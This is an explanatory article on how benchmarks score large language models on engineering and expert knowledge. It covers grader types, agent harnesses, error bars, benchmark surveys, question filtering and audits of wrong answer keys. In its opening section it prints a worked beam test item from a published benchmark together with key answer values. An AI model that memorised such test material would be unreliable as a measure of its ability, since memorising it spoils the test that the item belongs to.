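# Evaluating large language models on engineering and domain knowledge: how the benchmarks work and where they fail

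## How a benchmark turns a model's answers into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers, companies and governments use benchmarks to compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text in response to a prompt. Each question or task is called an item. Most items have an answer key, which contains the reference answers used for marking. The grader, which marks the model's answers, can be a few lines of code, an engineering simulator, a person or another language model. The published score is usually the average mark over all items. The procedure is much the same for benchmarks in general science, law, medicine, and civil, structural, mechanical, electrical and chemical engineering.

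### A beam problem from prompt to mark

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, print several engineering items in full. One concerns a steel beam that runs over two spans, 5.6 m and 4.6 m long. The prompt gives a load for each span (150 kN and 170 kN), the stiffness and strength of each cross-section, and the fact that the middle support sinks by 29 mm before any load arrives. Both loads grow by a common multiplier, the load factor. The model has four things to find:

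- the load factor at which the first plastic hinge forms (a hinge is a cross-section that has yielded right through and rotates without taking more bending);
- the place where that hinge forms;
- the largest load factor at which repeated loading settles into elastic behaviour;
- the bending moment that remains at the middle support after a given load has come and gone.

This is analysis of a beam that somebody has already chosen. Sizing one, where the engineer picks the section, is a further step.

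The model works without a calculator or code. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a short block of JSON, a format that programs can read. The block has labelled fields for a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve", and the four answers. A program extracts the block and marks only that. If the program finds no readable block, it counts the item as unsolved, even if the reasoning is sound.

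Yang and Wang computed the answer key with two solvers that use different algorithms, and the solvers' results differ by less than one part in a trillion on every graded answer. A model's answer normally passes if it is within 1% of the key, and an item counts as correct only if all four answers pass.

Working the first two parts by hand shows why that last rule matters. For a load factor λ, elastic analysis gives a bending moment of 80.5 − 155.6λ kN·m at the middle support and 41.7 + 129.2λ kN·m under the first load. The weaker section yields fully at 242.5 kN·m. The moment under the first load reaches that value first, so the first hinge forms there, at λ ≈ 1.555, and any answer for λ between about 1.539 and 1.570 passes. If the model leaves out the sinking support, the constant terms disappear and the first hinge forms at the middle support instead, at λ ≈ 1.558. That value is within the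 tolerance by coincidence, but the item fails because the location is wrong.

The main set has 20 solvable beams. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved all 20. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each solved 16, or 80%, but their failures had different causes. GPT-6-Sol returned a readable answer every time but got at least one value wrong on each of four beams. Gemini 4 Argon reached the 45-minute time limit on four beams without answering.

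### Answer formats and the graders that suit them

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark, because a program only has to find a letter in the model's answer. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search, has four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. MMLU-Pro, a broader test of academic subjects with 12,032 questions, has up to ten options, which lowers the score from guessing to about 10%. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, a catalogue of test settings from a company that supplies expert-written tasks to AI developers, lists both benchmarks as using a program to extract answers.

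Requiring a short exact answer removes the guessing, but the same right answer can be written in many ways. For example, a moment of 12.9 kN·m is also 12,900 N·m. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer doesn't match the expected pattern. Yang and Wang avoid this problem by fixing the units and the output fields in the prompt. The other remedy is to have a second language model decide whether two answers are equivalent, as Mercor does for Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test in which about three-quarters of the questions call for a short answer.

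Neither remedy catches a correct number that came from wrong working. *EngTrace* (2025) addresses this for engineering problems. A template generates each problem along with its full derivation, so the grader has every intermediate quantity. The grader checks the response against those quantities and recomputes the arithmetic it shows.

When the answer is code or a design file, the natural way to grade it is with a program that runs it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports from software projects, and a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked. A hardware benchmark from NVIDIA simulates the circuit description that the model wrote. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) applies the same idea to physical devices. It has 26 tasks, and each resulting design goes through an independent check of physical validity and performance. The best of 11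 configurations passed 5 tasks. These graders don't need a single right answer, since any design or code that works will pass, but they can't check a requirement that nobody wrote a test for.

Reports and memos need a rubric, a list of separately marked criteria, often with weights. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of professional engineering assignments, gives the example of a memo that corrects a construction cost estimate. Stating the corrected subtotal of $1,303,717.70 has a weight of 10, while presentation criteria have a weight of 1. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric had one criterion for the subtotal, with a weight of 10, and ten for presentation, each with a weight of 1, a memo that met all the presentation criteria but had the wrong subtotal would score 50%.

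A grader still has to decide whether each criterion is met. Anthropic treats human experts as the gold standard but notes that they are slow and expensive, which is why most large rubrics now go to a model judge, a language model used as the grader. Model judges are flexible, but their verdicts can change from one pass to the next, and they need calibration against people. Han and colleagues re-marked 1,159 runs to test how much the choice of judge mattered. On a second pass, the same judge repeated 98.7% of its verdicts on individual criteria. Gemini 4 Argon, a judge from another company, agreed with 95.5% of the second-pass verdicts. They also found a slight family bias, as Gemini 4 Argon's own score on the rubric tasks rose by 3.6 points when it was the judge, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose by 1.3. Because all the judges were language models, this check measures consistency, not whether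 a practising engineer would have given the same marks.

Scores can differ widely between question formats. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code. Proprietary models scored about 80–90% on the multiple-choice questions, while human experts rated answers to the open questions at around 50–70%. The two sets contain different questions, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But picking the right clause from a list is easier than producing it, and work that a regulator will read requires producing it.

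### Agents and harnesses

A model that answers the beam problem gives one reply and stops. An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as files, code and search. The harness is the software that gives the agent its tools, instructions and limits. (Engineers also use the word for the separate software that runs a test and collects the marks.)

In a cable-sizing assignment from *PLE*, the agent has to size a building's switchboards, cable trays and 32 circuits so that no cable carries more than its safe current and the voltage at the far end stays high enough. It opens drawings and spreadsheets, runs calculations and writes its deliverable files. Grading starts from those files, and only after the agent has finished. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, a closing message that the flight is booked likewise doesn't count unless the reservation exists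 in the database.

The harness controls what the agent can open, run and retry, so a score measures the model and harness together. Han and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 in seven harnesses and got average scores from 47.3% to 50.6%. For other models, the spread between harnesses ranged from 0.7 to 12.1 points.

An agent's results also vary from one attempt to the next. In *PLE*, the marks for a single task differed by 15.4 points on average across three attempts in the same harness, although the averages over all 85 tasks barely changed. The score therefore depends on how the benchmark combines attempts. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Which figure matters depends on whether someone will be there to pick out the successful attempt.

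### Sampling error

A score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent items correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is roughly how much the score would change if the test had used a different sample of $n$ questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

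The top score on Mercor's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard is 94.2% on 198 questions, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.942 × 0.058, or 0.0546. Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives 0.0166, a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 91% to 97.5%. Each question counts for about half a point, so a one-point lead amounts to about two more correct answers.

Mercor ran each of the 198 questions four times. The sound way to calculate the standard error is to average the four scores for each question and then measure the spread of the 198 averages. Miller warns against putting 792 into the formula in place of 198, which would halve the standard error, because four answers to one question are not four independent questions. The result of averaging first can be somewhat below 1.7 points, since repetition removes some of the run-to-run noise, but it doesn't reduce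 the uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

Other testers have recorded higher scores than 94.2%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at 96.3%, the same model at another effort setting second at 96.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash third at 95.3%. The standard errors for first and third place are about 1.3 and 1.5 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, or 2.0 points, which is larger than the 1.0-point gap between them. Miller recommends comparing models question by question, which is more precise because two models tend to miss the same questions and that shared difficulty cancels out. If the two models' question scores had a correlation of 0.5, a value he uses for illustration, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 1.4 points, still larger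 than the gap.

The formula becomes less accurate as benchmarks get smaller, and engineering benchmarks tend to be small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions the shortfall grew. The formula fails at a perfect score. Claude Opus 5.5's 20 beams out of 20 would have a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still gives reasonable results for scores near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%, and for 16 out of 20 from 58% to 92%. Even the question-by-question comparison leaves some doubt here. The two models differ on four beams, all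 in the same direction, and two equally good models that differed on four beams would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight.

Scores are even less certain when questions share material. Miller found that the proper standard error was about three times the simple one in a reading test where many questions concern the same passage. The same caution applies to *PLE*, where 44 of the 85 tasks draw on 12 project folders. Yet most published scores have no error bar, according to *evalci* (2026).

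An error bar accounts only for random sampling error. A score can also shift because the answer key is wrong, the model has already seen the questions (contamination), or the test is a poor match for the skill it is meant to measure (weak construct validity). Adding more questions of the same kind does not reduce these effects.

### What engineers do besides answer questions

Whoever wrote the beam problem had already chosen the section, the loads and the theory to apply. A practising engineer has to make those choices too. The work begins with finding the documents that govern the job, and a project folder in *PLE* contains 61 files on average, some of them superseded revisions or unrelated sheets. The design has to meet legally binding codes and also be worth building. Han and colleagues point out that two wiring schedules can pass every code check while one costs over 20% more to install.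 A licensed professional then signs the design, because a mistake can be expensive or kill people. The president of NCEES, the council responsible for the US licensing exams, told ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, that engineers who use AI still need to frame the problem properly and judge whether the result is reasonable. Most benchmarks leave this work out. According to *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, most so far have used fairly narrow tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem.

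## What surveys of language model benchmarks cover

Any claim about what benchmarks leave out, such as the claim that most of them set narrow tasks, requires looking at many benchmarks. Researchers do this in surveys. They search for papers, usually by keyword in academic databases, and choose which to keep. They then sort the benchmarks into categories, record the same facts about each one, such as its size or grader, and criticise the field as a whole. They mostly rely on what the benchmark papers report, and seldom rerun the tests or recheck the answer keys.

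### A catalogue of 283 benchmarks

*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 283 benchmarks into three groups. General benchmarks test language, knowledge and reasoning. Domain-specific benchmarks cover the natural sciences, the humanities and social sciences, and engineering and technology. Target-specific benchmarks cover risks (such as harmful or invented answers), agents, and other subjects ranging from travel planning to virtual pets.

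The tables are the most useful part. They list each benchmark's topic, language, item source, answer format, grader type, metric, number of items and number of citations. Comparing the rows shows how benchmarks across an area test models. In the knowledge table, six of the 12 benchmarks use only multiple choice, five mix formats, and one uses only written answers.

The survey also covers how and why the tests changed. Early knowledge tests such as TriviaQA mainly checked whether a model could find an answer in documents supplied with the question. MMLU used multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects without supplying documents, so a model had to rely on what it had learned in training. As models approached the maximum score, test writers made the questions harder. MMLU-Pro has a larger share of questions that require reasoning than MMLU, and SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions across 285 graduate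 disciplines.

Ni and colleagues find three faults in the field. Contamination inflates scores. Cultural and linguistic bias makes comparisons unfair, because many tests reflect an English-speaking, Western setting and can penalise a model that does better on other places and languages. Most tests also neglect process and change, since they mark the final answer without checking the reasoning behind it, and a fixed set of questions can't measure how well a model responds when the situation changes during a task.

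The survey describes its entries as representative but has no section on how they were found or what was left out. Some details also conflict. KoLA, a knowledge test, appears in two tables, once as monolingual with 19 datasets and once as bilingual with 500 items. SimpleSafetyTests has 3,000 items in its table row but 100 prompts in the text. Such slips are understandable in a summary of 283 benchmarks and don't undermine the taxonomy, but each test's own paper is a more reliable source for its size and format.

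### The engineering table

The engineering table has 23 rows. Counting them by field and adding up the citation column gives the following:

| Field | Benchmarks | Total citations | Benchmarks with no citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and information technology | 13 | 10,472 | 1 |
| Electrical and electronic | 5 | 400 | 3 |
| Mechanical, materials, aerospace and transport | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Civil and structural | 0 | – | – |

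Newer tests have had less time to collect citations. Even so, HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, has 4,970 citations, about 12 times as many as the ten non-software tests combined. Few researchers seem to have built on those ten tests by the time of the survey, which also means that few had checked them for mistakes.

The five electrical tests are mostly about chips. VerilogEval (156 problems) and RTLLM (30) test whether models can write circuit descriptions in a hardware description language, and FIXME (180) tests whether they can check such designs. CIRCUIT covers analog circuits, and ElecBench covers power dispatch and fault diagnosis on the grid.

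The mechanical group covers more than mechanical engineering. LLM4Mat-Bench tests how well models predict the properties of materials. AeroMfg-QA has 2,480 multiple-choice questions on aerospace manufacturing, Aviation-Benchmark covers a range of aviation tasks, and RepoSpace tests how well models write satellite software. Only CADBench, with 700 items, requires the model to write a script that produces a shape in computer-aided design (CAD) software. None of the 23 tests covers chemical engineering, although chemistry is a separate category under the natural sciences.

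Ni and colleagues credit engineering with some of the most rigorous tests in the field because the grader often runs the model's output instead of comparing it with a reference. Most of the software tests and simulation-based chip tests work this way, but fewer of the tests further down the table do. RepoSpace, for example, uses ROUGE-L and CodeBLEU, which measure how closely the model's code resembles a reference solution. Code can resemble the reference and still fail to run, so these metrics can miss failures that would matter in a satellite.

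The engineering chapter concludes that "a significant gap persists" between high benchmark scores and reliable use in critical engineering work. The authors cite nothing for this, and their tables have no column for scores, so the conclusion can't come from the catalogue. It may well be right, but it is their judgement rather than a finding. Based on the same judgement, they recommend tests of whole workflows from requirements to maintenance, standard protocols for safety and reliability, tasks that resist contamination, and measures of how well engineers and models work together.

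### Surveys that divide the field differently

*Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (Anjum, Arshad and colleagues, 2025) appeared two months earlier and surveys tests for particular fields, with an emphasis on models that handle images as well as text. The abstract lists seven disciplines, but the methods section lists eight. Unlike Ni and colleagues, Anjum and colleagues describe their search. They queried IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Scopus and preprint archives, gave priority to papers that introduce or apply benchmarks, and generally excluded purely theoretical work. The description is one paragraph long and doesn't give the number of papers they found or rejected. Their tables include a column for the models' results.

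Two surveys of language model benchmarks came out in the same summer, and both are presented as broad in coverage. One has an engineering table with 21 entries, none of which appear in the engineering table by Ni and colleagues.

Part of the explanation is that the surveys define engineering differently. Anjum and colleagues include industrial, software and systems engineering. They place LLM4Mat-Bench under science, while Ni and colleagues group it with mechanical engineering. Anjum and colleagues' table of benchmarks also includes other kinds of work, such as LLM4PLC, a method for generating code for industrial controllers, OptiGuide, a tool that explains supply chain decisions, and a survey of 947 software engineering papers. They list Platinum Benchmarks under reliability engineering, but it tests whether language models answer easy questions dependably once faulty answer keys have been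 cleaned up, not whether machinery is reliable. Their introduction also treats GPT-4o and o3, two different OpenAI models, as the same model.

But definitions don't explain every omission from the survey by Ni and colleagues. It leaves out DesignQA and FDM-Bench, which were both available before it was published and are mechanical engineering by any definition. DesignQA has 1,449 questions that test whether a model can apply the rules of a student racing-car competition to CAD images and engineering drawings. FDM-Bench tests whether models can find faults in the instructions for a 3D printer. Because the survey missed these, its empty row for civil engineering is weak evidence that no civil engineering tests existed.

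*Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era*, an April 2025 survey by Cao, Hong and colleagues, organises the field by five abilities instead of by profession: knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, understanding images and other media, and safety. It describes two changes in how researchers test models. They now test general abilities instead of separate tasks such as translation or summarisation, because one model does all of those tasks by generating text. They also increasingly use programs to refresh the questions and models to mark the answers, where they used to write and mark tests by hand.

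Cao and colleagues' main argument concerns what they call the evaluation generalisation issue. Models keep improving with size and training data, with no obvious ceiling, but cost limits how many questions a test can hold, so the gap between what models can do and what a test can cover grows. This gap also makes contamination worse, because a model that has memorised a small test looks strong on everything the test measures. They suggest looking at more than the score, for example at how much of its internal capacity a model uses to achieve that score, much as a teacher might rate one student above another for getting the same mark with less effort.

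As evidence, the survey cites GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems on which accuracy rose from 74% to 95% within two years. This shows that one test became too easy, not that test writers can't keep producing harder ones. The survey gives FrontierMath as an example of a harder test. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 3% on it, though that score is long out of date. The claim that any fixed test has a limited useful life is well supported, but the stronger claim that bounded tests can never keep up is still only a plausible argument about cost.

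*LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of how academic disciplines use language models, is the most direct of the surveys about civil engineering. Published in September 2025 and updated that November, it reports that nobody had built a comprehensive benchmark for numerical simulation, compliance checks, maintenance or structural design, and that researchers in these areas relied on case studies and human ratings. Its chapter on earth sciences and civil engineering therefore summarises tests from neighbouring subjects. GeoBench, for example, has 1,578 multiple-choice and 939 essay questions on geology, geography and environmental science, and other tests cover satellite images, geographic data analysis and urban planning.

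The review by Ye and colleagues had more material to draw on in mechanical engineering, where it reprints results from FEABench, a test of setting up physics simulations. The leading models in those results are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were already old when the update appeared. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their review may not be exhaustive.

### How quickly the catalogues date

Benchmark coverage of civil engineering began to grow within weeks of that update. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), published that December, tested 16 models on water engineering. Two more benchmarks followed in March 2026. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on construction drawings and project coordination, and *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) has over 57,000 items across nine engineering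 fields, including civil and chemical. *CivilBench* (2026), published in November, has questions about civil and structural engineering images. Its designers removed any question that a model could answer without seeing the image. With these benchmarks, the Hong Kong fire code test, and Yang and Wang's beams, the blank row in the 2025 table is out of date. Ye and colleagues' narrower complaint has held up better, since most of these tests require an answer about a design or a document, not a finished structural design.

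The number of CAD benchmarks has grown just as fast. Ni and colleagues listed one. A year later, *CADEngBench* (2026) cited at least four others, including Text2CAD-Bench and MUSE, which tests whether a generated part can be manufactured and assembled.

Cao and colleagues plan for this by maintaining an online list that other researchers can correct and extend, which helps with omissions as long as somebody keeps it up. The surveys of 2026 instead tend to cover narrower questions and state their limits more exactly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), published in October with a cut-off of August 2026, covers benchmark compression, meaning ways to estimate a model's full score from a fraction of the questions. It also reports that studies use such different test settings that their results are hard to compare or combine. Differences between harnesses are one reason. This problem applies to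 surveys in general, and a survey that prints scores from different papers side by side can easily mislead.

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) has the clearest selection rule of the group. It covers papers about language models from four leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. Several models labelled each paper by the abilities it studied, an arbitration step settled disagreements, and experts reviewed the results. Another team could repeat this process. However, the rule excludes work published elsewhere, and engineers often publish in engineering journals. For example, it would exclude AECBench, a knowledge test for architecture, engineering and construction that was published in *Advanced Engineering Informatics* and is cited in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*.

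Outside software, surveys of a single engineering field mostly review applications and treat testing as one topic among several. One such survey covers language models in architecture, engineering and construction. Another, cited in *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark of building engineering projects, reviews 66 studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning and calls for benchmarks validated in real settings.

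The related-work section of a new benchmark paper is often the best guide to the latest tests in a narrow field. It is more current than any survey, and its authors know the subject. But they also have a reason to find a gap, since a new benchmark is easier to justify if nothing like it exists. The ERI and water engineering papers both say that their fields lacked an adequate test. Both claims may be true, but they are also arguments for publishing the papers.

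### Which complaints rest on measurements

The surveys agree on many of the field's problems, but they often cite overlapping literature, so their agreement is not necessarily independent confirmation. The evidence for each problem needs to be checked separately.

Ni and colleagues claim that benchmarks suffer from contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. They support this with citations, one of them to an earlier paper by Ni and others, and do no testing of their own. Anjum and colleagues cite a measurement from StackEval, a test of programming help, in which the best results fell from 95.5% on older questions to 83% on recent ones. Contamination would produce such a drop. But the recent questions also cover newer technologies, which would be harder even for a model that had seen none of the questions in training, so the 12.5-point drop can't all be attributed to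 contamination.

The complaint about language also has some evidence behind it, though the evidence is indirect. On XTREME, which covers 40 languages from 12 families, models did much worse when they moved from English to languages with more complex word forms. This is evidence that models are worse in those languages, but the survey doesn't test whether English-centred tests rank models unfairly. The tables show that little testing happens in more than one language, since 20 of the 23 engineering rows are labelled "monolingual". For engineers, the country may matter more than the language. Ni and colleagues note that most legal benchmarks apply to one country's law, and the same problem arises with building codes.

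The catalogue's metrics column is good evidence that tests ignore process, at least for the tests chosen for inclusion. Nearly every engineering entry lists a pass rate, an accuracy figure or a similarity score for the finished output. The main exception is ElecBench, which also rates logic and stability.

Other warnings had no measurements to support them at the time. Ni and colleagues warn that a model judge may reward writing that resembles its own, which they call an "epistemological crisis". Han and colleagues later measured a slight family bias, which suggests that the problem is real but small, at least where a detailed rubric leaves the judge little discretion.

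These surveys give the least support to the claim that matters most to engineers, that good scores don't translate into dependable work. Anjum and colleagues make a similar claim, which they call the "last mile problem", and offer as evidence that GPT-4 did poorly on specialised financial questions and that models good at general programming struggled with the libraries and workflows of particular industries. But this evidence compares results on one test with results on another. A direct check would compare models with engineers on the same jobs, and *Buildrix* notes that earlier studies in building engineering had not established how the two compare on quality, time and cost. Its first release has eight tasks, taken from projects that practitioners had completed, with the engineer's result, hours and cost on record.

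Some researchers have started to evaluate benchmarks instead of summarising them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studies saturation systematically, and *Benchmark^2* (2026) runs 11 models on existing benchmarks to judge the benchmarks' quality. This takes far more computing than a literature search, so the coverage is narrow. *Benchmark^2* covers only text-based tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, and says that adding proprietary models would make its results more general.

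## How tests of expert knowledge are written and checked

Most of the knowledge tests in the surveys are closed-ended, meaning each question has one accepted answer. Designers choose the fields, collect or write questions, add wrong options if the test is multiple choice, remove easy questions, ask experts to check the rest, and publish some or all of the questions, in roughly that order. Five well-known tests show how this process changed as models got better at each one: MMLU, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

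### Choosing fields and finding questions

The choice of fields decides how much engineering a test contains, and in most of these tests that is very little.

| Test | Year | Questions | Options per question | Engineering content | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | about 15,900 | 4 | 1 subject of 57 (electrical), about 1% of questions | 43.9% |
| GPQA | 2023 | 448, with 198 in the Diamond set | 4 | none | 39% |
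| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | 12,032 | up to 10 | 969 questions (8%) | 72.6% |
| SuperGPQA | 2025 | 26,529 | about 10 | 7,892 questions (30%) | 61.8% |
| HLE | 2025 | 2,500 | none, or 5 or more | about 4% of questions | 13.4% |

SuperGPQA is the exception, though it counts computer science as engineering. Questions for HLE could be on any academic subject, and 41% of those published are in mathematics, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

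In practice HLE tests even less engineering than the 4% suggests, because many of its engineering questions need an image and drop out when a tester runs only the text questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) breaks the launch scores down by subject. Every engineering score matches a whole number of questions out of 111 for the full test, or out of 62 for the text-only version, so about 44% of the engineering questions need an image, compared with 14% of the whole test. The best engineering score at launch was DeepSeek-R1's 14.5%, which is nine questions out of 62. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the best overall score, got four. These counts are too small to rank models on engineering.

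Benchmark designers have changed how they find questions more than which fields they cover. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), students gathered MMLU's questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. These questions cost little, but they may well have been in a model's training data. The MMLU-Pro team took more than half of its questions from MMLU and most of the rest from a website of worked science and engineering problems. SuperGPQA also draws on existing material, which specialists selected.

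GPQA and HLE consist of newly written questions. For GPQA, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) paid people who had PhDs, or were working towards them, to write the questions. HLE attracted nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions. Its organisers offered co-authorship and a prize fund of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

Wrong options need to be plausible, or test-takers can rule them out without knowing the subject. MMLU's four options per question came from its source exams. GPQA's question writers had to explain why each wrong option was tempting and why it was wrong. For MMLU-Pro, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write extra options, bringing most questions up to ten. This made guessing harder, but some of the machine-written "wrong" options were correct, so reviewers had to check the questions for such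 cases. Most HLE questions avoid this problem because they have no options.

### Keeping the questions that models fail

MMLU did not filter its questions by difficulty. MMLU-Pro tested eight small models on its candidate questions and dropped any question that more than four of them answered correctly, which mainly removed trivial ones.

Before contributors could submit a question to HLE, the website tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which were among the strongest models of the time, and on two more OpenAI models if it had no image. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, because it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. Some 6,000 of those became candidates for the final test, and the organisers published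 2,500.

Filtering questions against models has two side effects. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key, and the designers keep only the questions that one model fails.

| Type of question | Written | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Right key, model always solves it | 720 | 0 |
| Right key, model solves it half the time | 80 | 40 |
| Right key, model never solves it | 150 | 150 |
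| Wrong key | 50 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | 238 |

The model gets 762 of the original 1,000 questions marked correct, or 76%, including two where it happened to match a wrong answer key. On the finished test, the same model can score only on the 40 questions it failed by bad luck the first time. It will solve about 20 of them, for a score of 8%. This low score mostly reflects how the designers chose the questions.

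The other side effect concerns the wrong keys. They were 5% of the questions written and are 20% of the questions kept, because a model that works out the true answer "fails" a question with a wrong key. In general, if a share $w$ of the questions written have wrong keys, and the model fails a fraction $f_w$ of those and $f_s$ of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys in the finished test is

$$\frac{w f_w}{w f_w + (1-w) f_s}$$

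As models improve, they fail a smaller share of the sound questions ($f_s$), so broken questions make up more of the finished test. If a stronger model failed only 50 of the 950 sound questions, the finished test would have 50 sound questions and about 48 broken ones. Requiring several models to fail each question has a similar effect, since each extra model removes more sound questions but hardly any questions with wrong answer keys. Contributors can also revise a question until the models fail it, which may make the question harder or just break it.

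HLE's launch scores fit the first effect. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, although both had already failed nearly every question once. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design and warn that small changes near zero don't mean much. But the filter doesn't fully explain them, because xAI's Grok 2, a model of the same generation that wasn't used in the filter, scored only 3.0%. This suggests that most of the questions really were hard or had wrong answer keys, and that the filter models hadn't just been unlucky.

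Models' scores on *HLE* have since risen considerably. Mercor's leaderboard lists a top score of 53.2% on 2,158 public questions. The older tests leave far less room for improvement. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by early 2025, and the top score Artificial Analysis lists for GPQA Diamond is 96.3%.

### Expert review and release

Human reviewers have to catch any wrong answer keys that a filter misses. In the invented example, if reviewers caught half of the wrong keys and rejected no other questions, the share of questions with wrong keys would fall from 20% to 11%.

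GPQA's review was more demanding than HLE's. Each question was answered by two specialists in the field other than its author, and by three skilled people from other fields, who could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%. A question entered the Diamond set only if both specialists agreed with the answer key and most of the outsiders got it wrong. This also filters for difficulty, but more safely than HLE's filter does, because someone other than the author must independently reach the same answer.

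HLE's reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. A second round of reviewers and organisers then approved the final selection. But Phan and colleagues say reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes. Reviewers mainly checked whether the question followed the guidelines, for example by having a single precise answer. Five minutes is rarely enough to redo a graduate-level derivation, so the contributor's own answer often went into the key without a full independent check.

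After release, the organisers paid for reports of errors, had students at leading US universities solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions whose answers were easy to find by web search. To find those, they inspected by hand each question that a model answered correctly with a search tool but incorrectly without one.

Finally, a test's organisers decide how much of it to publish. The HLE organisers kept some questions private so that they could tell whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones. Private questions are harder to leak, but outsiders can't check the answers. All the audits below depended on public questions.

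### What auditors found in the answer keys

Even easy, unfiltered tests contain mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2025) rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% of the test's questions have errors. The error rate varied widely by subject, and more than half of the virology questions they checked had errors.

HLE's error rate appears to be higher, as one would expect from its filter. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the answers to the chemistry and biology questions against published research. It concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

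The organisers responded with their own review, using several experts per question and giving the original author a chance to reply. On a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answer keys. Counting every question to which at least one expert objected raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. The organisers estimate 15.4% for the public test as a whole. Phan and colleagues say this estimate used a sample of 300 questions, while *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives 200. With 200, sampling error alone would be about five points either way.

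Part of the dispute is about what counts as a mistake. The organisers point out that one reviewer may know of a decades-old paper that the others missed, and that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option listed, not for a statement that is true without qualification. Both points are fair, and they are good reasons not to trust a lone reviewer. The organisers also argue, less convincingly, that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience and are hard to confirm in the literature. That may well be true, but if only the contributor can confirm an answer, nobody else can tell whether a model that gives a different one is wrong. The organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep updating with corrections and new questions.

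Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, came across the problem in physics while preparing a different experiment. They started with 228 HLE questions in physics and neighbouring subjects, kept the text-only ones with short exact answers, then removed by hand those that needed only a remembered fact. Of the remaining 99, they found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers, and they reported these to the organisers. The 99 questions aren't a random sample, so the 16% can't be generalised to the whole test, but it is close to the organisers' own estimate.

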